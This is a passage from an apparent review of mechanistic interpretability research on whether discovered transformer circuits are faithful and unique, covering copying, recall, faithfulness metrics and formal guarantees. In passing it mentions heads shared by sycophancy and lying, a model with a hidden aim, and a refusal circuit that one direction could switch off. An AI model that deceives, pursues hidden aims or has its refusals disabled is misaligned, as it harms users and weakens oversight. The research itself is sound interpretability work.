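Liu also let the small models write their own solutions. Their final answers matched the last number in the solution 96 to 97 per cent of the time, and 90.5 to 95.7 per cent of the time when the answer was wrong. Liu considers the second figure strong evidence that the models copy the answer rather than calculate it, but a model that made a mistake in an early step, calculated the rest correctly and reported the result would produce the same match. The edited solutions are better evidence, but they test only how the model gets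 its final answer from a written solution. The model may well have calculated "30" when it first wrote it.

Calling the circuit algorithmic doesn't settle whether the model copies or calculates, because both are operations. The test for an algorithmic circuit does settle it, because copying and calculating give different answers when the steps and the last number disagree. A model could use one circuit to write the steps and another to report the result, so the likely mistake is to assume that a single circuit does the whole task.

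The evidence for the copying circuit is uneven. Silencing five heads in Llama lowered its accuracy from 99 to 79 per cent, while silencing five in Qwen had no effect.

### Heads that work on two tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 medium. The first is the indirect object task, and the second describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. The two circuits contain 32 different heads in total and share 25 of them. In both tasks, largely the same heads detect the repeated word ("John" or "pencil"), and largely the same heads copy the answer.

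The circuits differ mainly in how they choose what to copy. In the name task, inhibition heads direct attention away from the repeated name. In the colour task, other heads supply information about which object the question is about. The inhibition heads are active there too, but they attend to all the colours and don't help.

GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions correctly. When Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. Changing the inhibition heads also made the copying heads attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. This is better evidence than the rise in accuracy, which is unsurprising because the researchers used their knowledge of which colours were wrong to set the heads' attention.

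A component shared by several circuits doesn't always perform the same operation in each. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. When the nodes were attention heads and whole MLP layers, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. These layers may do general work that any task needs.

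With single MLP neurons as nodes, the difference rose to 29.4 points, but the neurons in the circuit varied from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 3.9 per cent of the circuit for one example. With heads and layers as nodes, the figure was 88.6 per cent. A circuit can look general or specialised depending on which units a researcher chooses as nodes.

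This is less of a problem for Merullo and colleagues, who compared only attention heads and checked what they did. They also note that in GPT-2 small, the circuit for choosing a later year shares essentially no heads with the one for indirect objects. But counting shared heads would not have been enough. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cautions that two tasks with yes-or-no answers may produce the answer in the same way but weigh the evidence differently.

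Different lists of heads can make circuits look more separate than they are. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied models' tendency to reuse material from the prompt. Searches on different tasks selected different heads, but a core group worked across all the tasks.

The three kinds apply better to whole circuits than to their parts. An attention head that copies both names and colours belongs to two algorithmic circuits, and it could also be part of a behavioural circuit for agreeing with the user.

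### Recalling a stored fact

The Dallas circuit relies on two stored facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. Recalling them isn't detection, because neither fact is in the prompt. It isn't a general operation either, because a researcher who understood exactly how a model looks up capitals couldn't predict its answer for a new state without also knowing what it had stored.

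Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, similarly distinguish two kinds of learned features. Value-like features are tied to stored information, such as the country a city is in. Pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a random word.

Researchers removed one feature at a time from Gemma-2-2B, in many contexts, and recorded how the logits changed. A feature that always had the same effect would move the logits along a single direction, but few value-like or pointer-like features did. The effects of value-like features more often stayed within a few directions. Those of pointer-like features were mostly scattered, which makes sense if the effect depends on the word the model is copying.

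The two sets of features did not overlap, but Hoang and colleagues selected them by different methods. They chose value-like features by whether swapping them transferred a city's country, and pointer-like features by how regularly they were active across examples. One autoencoder yielded 2,828 features for countries and at most 22 for any of the copying and rule-following tasks. The different selection methods may have produced some of the contrast between the two sets.

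It is better to treat recall as a fourth kind of circuit than as an algorithmic circuit that takes its content from the weights, because the usual test for algorithmic circuits, trying new content, would not work for recall. The test for recall is whether a researcher can change one stored fact without changing related ones. In the task with cities, for example, replacing part of the model's representation of Paris with the matching part for Tokyo should change the country to Japan but leave the language and continent the same.

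Many tasks would still require both information from the prompt and knowledge from training. For example, when a prompt lists English words with their German translations and ends with "apple", the examples show that the task is translation, but the model has to recall "Apfel" from training.

### What activates a feature and what it changes

The test for a feature circuit is mostly about inputs. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows why this can be misleading. It gives features in two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. Applying the output matrix to a feature's direction shows which 20 tokens the feature most promotes, and both scores use this list. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on the list. The output score measures how much more likely the listed tokens become when the feature is strengthened.

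Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. An early feature that responds to "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Greatly strengthening it made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A later feature that promotes "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderately strengthening it made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

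High input scores were typical of the first half of the network and high output scores of the last third. Features in between scored low on both. They may still be important, since a feature that responds to one set of words and influences another only indirectly would score low on both.

Two features can respond to the same inputs and have different effects. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a preliminary report from Anthropic, describes two features that are both active on the word "green". Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red. Suppressing the other left that answer unchanged but changed the answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from the code for green to the code for blue. The first feature connects to later features for naming colours, and the second to features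 for writing colour codes.

Goel and colleagues tested whether such connections help predict the effects of steering. They ranked each feature's connections by the weights between features, adjusted for how often the two are active together. They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt when steered, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

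| Information about each feature | Average rank score |
|---|---|
| Texts that most activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Predictions from the texts alone were little better than guessing. Adding the connections helped, but the predictions were still poor, and ten groups is a small sample. The result supports extending the test for a feature circuit to include what later parts of the network do with the circuit's output. Olah and colleagues included this among their arguments for the curve detectors, so the test without it is weaker than the best work it is based on.

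### Routing and content in an agent's memory

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, make a different distinction, between circuits that route information and circuits that hold its content. They studied mem0, software that gives a chatbot a memory across conversations. It calls the model once to extract facts from a conversation (writing), once to decide whether to add, update, delete or leave stored facts (managing), and once to answer later questions from those facts (reading). "Routing" here means the managing decision, not the movement of information by attention heads.

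For each call, the researchers ablated ten features that recurred in the traced circuits and measured how much the probability of the model's chosen token changed, compared with ablating random features in the same layers. In Qwen3-0.6B, the difference was 0.259 for managing but only 0.004 for writing and 0.012 for reading. In the 4-billion-parameter version, all three differences were large, at 0.417 for managing, 0.697 for writing and 0.374 for reading. Two Gemma 3 models showed the same order.

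Mao and colleagues conclude that small models route memories before they can reliably extract or use the facts. In one failure, the smallest Qwen model overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. It still answered 34 per cent of memory questions correctly, so it must have some way of reading memories. The transcoders cover only MLP layers, and ten features may capture a choice between four words more easily than an open-ended answer.

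The separation does help to find which call caused an error. Ablating the features for each call identified the responsible call in 76.2 per cent of Qwen3-8B's failures, compared with 73.1 per cent for a language model that read the full record.

Routing and content each span the three kinds. To manage a memory, a model has to detect what a new fact is about, compare it with stored facts and choose an action. The division between routing and content also varies between systems, because the circuit depends on the work done in each call, not on the call's name. In A-MEM, the managing call rewrites notes as well as choosing between actions, and it uses a late feature that mem0 uses only for content.

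### Levels of a hierarchy or answers to different questions

One way to explain the mixed cases is to treat the kinds as levels, with behaviours built from operations and operations built from detectors. The false-label heads fit this hierarchy well. Some part of the network must first represent a beet as belonging with the other vegetables, the heads then copy the label, and the copying produces imitation. The shift from input features in early layers to output features in late ones also fits. If the hierarchy holds, researchers could explain many behaviours with a fairly small set of operations, as Merullo and colleagues hope.

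However, operations can also produce feature detectors. The duplicate-token heads detect a repeated name by comparing tokens, and Claude 3.5 Haiku detects the end of a line by counting and comparing. In the model with a hidden aim, features for the chat format activate the bias features with no known copying or comparing in between. Lower levels also don't determine higher ones, since silencing the heads that sycophancy and lying share made one model agree with users more and another agree less.

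Alternatively, the kinds are ways of describing a circuit, and the right one depends on the question. For the false-label heads, a researcher can ask what activates them, what rule they follow, or when a model imitates mistakes. This view easily accounts for shared heads and mixed circuits, but it could be used to justify any label. The tests prevent this because a circuit can fail them under every description. For example, the circuit for later years recovered only part of the model's performance on lists of increasing years, regardless of how a researcher described it.

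The second view fits the evidence better, although some individual circuits are hierarchical. The model has at least two "green" features, each connected to a different use. This is a particular problem for a general hierarchy, which would be most useful if one detector of green supplied every operation that needs the colour. A researcher could check how common this is by finding every feature that responds to one property, suppressing them one at a time, and testing the model on naming, copying and recall. If most of the features affected only one task each, the detectors would be parts of particular operations more than a common base for them.

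## Whether a discovered circuit is the model's own mechanism

Sorting circuits by what they do is useful only if the model uses them. A search algorithm can return a circuit for almost any task, and the claim that this circuit is the model's own mechanism can be wrong in three ways. The circuit may not reproduce the model's behaviour. It may reproduce the behaviour no better than many other circuits in the same model. Or it may contain the right components, but researchers may misinterpret what they do.

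### How the ablation changes the score

Faithfulness scores are the usual evidence that a circuit reproduces a behaviour, but researchers must make several choices when calculating them. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders list six, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what values to substitute and whether to ablate at every position in the text. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

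They then rescored the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, which had recovered 87 per cent of the model's score in the original study. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections at particular positions but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating edges at those positions, which fits the description better, gave a median score well over 100 per cent. Scores fell when the replacement values came from a single other sentence instead of an average over many, and when the ablation covered every position. Some combinations gave scores below zero, which means the circuit favoured the wrong name.

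A circuit's score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they divided first. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

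The substituted values also affect what the circuit has to compute. An average over similar sentences preserves whatever those sentences have in common, such as the signal that a name should come next. Zeros remove that signal too, so a circuit tested with zeros must also compute that the answer is a name.

A set of prompts has no single correct circuit until a researcher chooses the kind of ablation. Miller and colleagues showed this in a tiny transformer whose weights come directly from a written program. The program calculates what share of the characters so far are "x", and one edge in it carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with its value from another prompt changes nothing, and the edge seems unnecessary. Setting the value to zero removes the positions and breaks the program. Three search algorithms had seemed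 to miss part of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it using the same kind of ablation as the algorithms.

### Statistical tests that most circuits fail

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with three strict tests.

- **Equivalence.** On each prompt, either the circuit or the full model scores higher. Each should come out ahead about half the time, and the circuit fails if its share is clearly outside the range of 40 to 60 per cent.
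- **Independence.** After the researcher knocks out the circuit, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relationship to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should change the score more than removing an edge from a random path that the researcher has added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to two circuits from programs compiled into transformers and to four that researchers had discovered in trained models. One of the four completes argument names in the documentation of Python functions.

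| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit that scored very slightly below the model on every prompt would fail the equivalence test, so a failure may not be serious. Passing the equivalence or independence test may also be weak evidence, because a circuit passes if the data don't show a fault, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often faulty circuits pass. The induction and documentation circuits also came from small toy transformers.

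The failures on minimality are easier to interpret. The later-year and indirect object circuits contain much of what matters for the task, along with unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the later-year circuit and about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Yet both circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90 per cent as large as the whole model.

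Shi and colleagues also found a problem with measuring necessity. When they replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, knocking out the entire model did less damage on these two tasks than knocking out only the circuit. This didn't happen when they replaced activations with zeros. A large drop in performance after an ablation is therefore not enough to show that a circuit is good.

### Ranking the search methods

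*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark with four tasks and five models so that search methods could be compared using the same tasks and scores. One part ranks methods by the faithfulness of their circuits over a range of sizes. The best methods either estimated the effect of each edge, as EAP-IG does, or learned which edges to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a later competition on the benchmark, reports good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components with unstable effects.

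A method that ranks well on the MIB benchmark may not do well on other tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, notes that a version of EAP-IG had the best average on MIB. On the paper's own copying task, however, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the accuracy of models above 160 million parameters, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 per cent. EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so its top edges may not connect into working paths.

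Ranking by faithfulness also assumes that a higher score means a better circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on pairs of circuits of equal size. Their faithfulness score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. They also measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts or, in the task involving years, how often it gave a valid later year. Across four language-model tasks, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on new prompts in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the search method.

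Choosing by the score in these cases led to an average loss of only 0.9 to 2 percentage points. When Geng and colleagues calculated the score with zeros instead of activations from other prompts, the worse circuit scored better in 38 to 44 per cent of pairs, and the average loss for one method was nearly 12 points.

Some disagreement is unsurprising, because output probabilities can shift without changing the most likely answer. Geng and colleagues found evidence for another cause, which they call context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so those components compute under conditions that may never occur in the intact model. To test this, the researchers took 100 pairs of circuits for which the score had favoured the worse circuit on two separate sets of prompts. Restoring some of the normal signals outside the circuits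 corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. In 60 of those, about 5 per cent of the restorable groups of connections was enough.

This is good evidence that distorted inputs contribute to the problem. But Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 restorations per pair and selected only pairs with a wrong ranking, so the test doesn't show how often a restoration would make a correct ranking wrong. Their results are empirical and don't prove that faithfulness must fail.

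### Many circuits that fit one network

Even when a circuit reproduces a behaviour perfectly, other circuits may do so too. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example in which a network with six parts receives two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1, and 0 otherwise. This operation is called XOR and written ⊕.

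| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | *b* | *a* | *a* | *a* ⊕ *b* | *a* ⊕ *b* | 0 |

Equal outputs cancel in pairs, so the whole network outputs *b*. Part 1 alone also outputs *b*, as do parts 2 and 4 together, because *a* ⊕ (*a* ⊕ *b*) = *b*. These two circuits share no parts, and their descriptions differ because one passes *b* along and the other calculates it. No test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them.

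In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in trained networks. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced each network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms fitted, and one algorithm could fit different parts of the activations. Bayat Makou and colleagues add that the number of valid explanations in this study grew dramatically with network size.

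These counterexamples show that the usual criteria can't guarantee a unique explanation. They don't show how many explanations meet those criteria for a particular behaviour in a language model, because nobody can list all the candidates in a network that large.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for rival circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used a longer version of the induction pattern, in which the model reads five random tokens, a target, ten more tokens and the first five again, and then has to produce the target. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, drawing them from four frequency bands and a mixed control group. For each model, they ran ACDC on three separate samples from each of these five groups, which gave 75 circuits in total.

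In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37 per cent of the edges that appeared in either. A researcher might conclude from this difference that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the strict core, the edges common to all five bands, and added the edges found in only one band. These helped almost equally on rare and common words, whereas edges specialised for rare words should have done little for common ones. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others.

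| Model | Edges in circuit | Overlap between bands | Accuracy of strict core, relative to full circuit | Benefit to other bands, relative to own band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 76% | 71% | 81% |
| 160M | 12.3% | 56% | 67% | 93% |
| 410M | 4.4% | 43% | 53% | 96% |
| 1B | 9.1% | 47% | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 37% | 14% | 97% |

The strict core was often not enough by itself. But a looser core, containing the edges found in at least three of the five groups, recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The researchers left the smallest model out of this estimate because it often failed the task.

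Much of the variation was unrelated to word frequency. Even within the same frequency band, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges in the largest model appeared in all three circuits, but the circuits worked about equally well on one another's samples. A researcher therefore can't tell from a single search which edges are essential and which the algorithm could have replaced with others.

The method might have been unable to detect a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tested it on models with a known one. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used attention heads for copying and MLP layers for the table. In all six, the circuits for the two rules overlapped little, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect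 separate mechanisms when they are this distinct.

Circuits had a small advantage on their own band, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but the larger models then performed close to chance, so this is weak evidence that it was an artefact. The edges also connect whole heads and MLP layers and apply at every position, so rare and common words could still use different features inside the same head.

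A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results. The circuits differed between bands but still worked across them, and the edges shared by most groups recovered nearly all the accuracy. However, both tasks are simple, and all the models come from one family.

### Why keeping whole nodes inflates accuracy

Many studies test a circuit by keeping its nodes and all their outgoing edges intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected edges. For the strict core of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, keeping all outgoing edges raised accuracy by 85 percentage points.

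Suppose a head has edges to 200 later components and the search selects three of them. If a test keeps only the selected edges, the head's clean output goes along those three and the other 197 carry corrupted values. If the test keeps the whole node, the clean output goes along all 200. If the search missed an important edge from that head, keeping the node restores it without the researcher noticing. The strict core touches many of the circuit's nodes, so keeping those nodes restores much of what the core lacks.

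A test that considers only which heads a circuit uses can't distinguish two circuits that connect the same heads differently. For example, a comparison of heads showed that GPT-2 medium uses largely the same ones to choose names and colours. This supports the claim that the two tasks share components, but a researcher would have to compare edges to show that the components are connected in the same way.

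### One mechanism in many circuits

Despite these results, a family of equivalent circuits can still share one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found evidence for this in copying. The strict core contained a disproportionate number of previous-token heads and, in the larger models, induction heads. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it included all 25 heads that attend to the answer as an induction head should. The account of how the induction circuit works can therefore be right even though more than one list of edges is correct.

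They also replaced the residual stream at the end of one prompt with that from another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the second prompt at least 94 per cent of the time, whether or not its tokens came from the same band. This is consistent with a shared mechanism, but the swaps worked best in late layers, where the answer may already be present, so they are weaker evidence of how the model found it.

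The reply doesn't work for every family of circuits. In the XOR example, the two circuits give the same outputs but have no common part that could be a shared mechanism. Shared components don't establish a single mechanism either. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which the same name mover head carried different internal signals on differently worded sentences. To establish one mechanism, a researcher has to find a common core and show that its intermediate steps are the same.

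The circuits may differ because the search is unstable, because several small circuits are equally good approximations, or because the model has several working pathways, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues found direct evidence for the first two explanations but not for the third. If a model does have several pathways, a complete account has to include them all, so a smaller circuit would describe the model less well.

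### What the formal results prove

Tests on samples leave open whether a circuit fails on an input that nobody tried. Hadad and colleagues address this with software that can prove statements about every input in a continuous region. They attach a copy of the circuit to the same input as the full network and bound the difference between the outputs. If *G* is the network, *C* the circuit and α the fixed values outside the circuit, the guarantee is

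$$\|f_C(z \mid \text{rest} = \alpha) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta$$

for every input *z* within a chosen distance of the example images. A second guarantee keeps the images fixed and covers every value that the components outside the circuit could take on inputs from a chosen region. This deals with part of the problem that Miller and colleagues raised, because the result no longer depends on one set of replacement values.

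They also prove what different searches guarantee about circuit size. A single pass through the parts, deleting each one the circuit can do without, may leave some that aren't needed. Repeating the pass until no single part can be deleted guarantees that each remaining part is individually necessary, but the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of parts. The resulting circuit may still contain groups of parts that could be deleted together. In the XOR example, parts 1, 2 and 3 form such a circuit, because parts 2 and 3 cancel each other.

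The guarantees depend on the chosen regions and the permitted error, and the first also depends on the fixed values. Hadad and colleagues tested them on image classifiers, not language models. A circuit guaranteed to match the network may not be the only one that does. In the XOR example, the smallest circuit is part 1, but the network uses all six parts to produce its output. The guarantee behind Certified Circuits instead concerns changes to the set of photographs used in the search.

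Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply similar software to sparse autoencoders and transcoders. For a transcoder, they prove that

$$\|\text{MLP}(h) - \text{TC}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta$$

for every activation *h* in a region around those produced by paraphrases of a sentence. The left-hand side is the largest error in any coordinate, so a small δ means that the transcoder stays close to the MLP layer throughout the region. In GPT-2, the gaps were substantial in all layers and generally larger for transcoders than for autoencoders. Attacks found real errors that also grew in later layers, so the growth wasn't just a sign that the proofs were too cautious.

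Training an autoencoder to suit the proof lowered the proven limit on its error by about 90 per cent. But only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 when the input was paraphrased. Each proof also covers only one layer, using a region built from activations the researchers collected at that layer. Because the proofs don't trace all possible paraphrases from the input through the whole model, they can't certify a circuit that spans many layers. A small error also doesn't show that the features are labelled correctly.

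### The limits of attribution graphs

These errors matter for attribution graphs, because the replacement model behind each graph matches the original model on the chosen prompt only with error nodes added. Ladner and Althoff object that correcting each input separately partly defeats the aim of reproducing the mechanism. An exact match on one prompt doesn't show that the same features would explain the model's behaviour on a similar prompt.

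Replacing one word with a synonym left, on average across GPT-2's layers, roughly 11 of an autoencoder's 20 most active features in the top 20, and roughly 18 of a transcoder's. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, roughly 5 of the autoencoder's and 14 of the transcoder's remained. The features may still describe the model accurately, because GPT-2 may also be treating the sentences differently. Its prediction changed for 21 per cent of the paraphrases that replaced only one word.

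The second part of MIB tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that represents a given variable, so that changing that part alters the output as expected. Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons, which raises another concern about learned features. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns the relevant part of the activation from examples of the variable. A researcher therefore has to propose the variable first, whereas an autoencoder can suggest one that nobody had thought of.

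Attribution graphs also leave attention patterns unexplained, as in the graph for antonyms. A description based only on the visible edges could attribute to the wrong features what the attention heads compute.

Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of prompts, so the published examples are a selection, probably weighted towards computations that the method handles well. The interventions on the original model are good evidence for those examples, but they provide little evidence about the other three-quarters, where the mechanism may be more complicated or the transcoder may have missed it.

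### How the doubts affect each kind of circuit

Rival circuits are a minor concern for the curve detectors, because the researchers could read all the weights into each neuron and didn't have to choose one small subgraph from many. They matter more for image circuits that an algorithm finds by pruning, because the selected neurons can change with the example photographs. The description of the curve detectors could still be wrong, and this risk is greater for detectors in text, where researchers see the model through a learned dictionary.

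Algorithmic circuits are the easiest to test for faithfulness, because the right answer is usually known and new inputs are easy to generate. Finding several circuits for the same behaviour casts little doubt on a claim about the operation if they all perform the same steps, as the copying circuits seem to. It casts more doubt on a claim that a particular edge is essential. The description is most likely to be wrong when two algorithms give the same answers, as the clock and pizza algorithms do for modular addition.

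Behavioural circuits are the hardest to test in all three respects. For example, the refusal circuit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has high faithfulness under one choice of corruption, but another choice could have given a different score and a different circuit.

The copying study suggests a way to check. A researcher could extract several refusal circuits from requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm. They could then keep only the selected edges and test each circuit on the other requests by having the model write full replies. If the circuits were interchangeable and a common core produced most of the refusals, that would be good evidence for one mechanism. If each circuit worked only on its own kind of request, the model would probably have several ways of refusing, even if a single direction could switch them all off.
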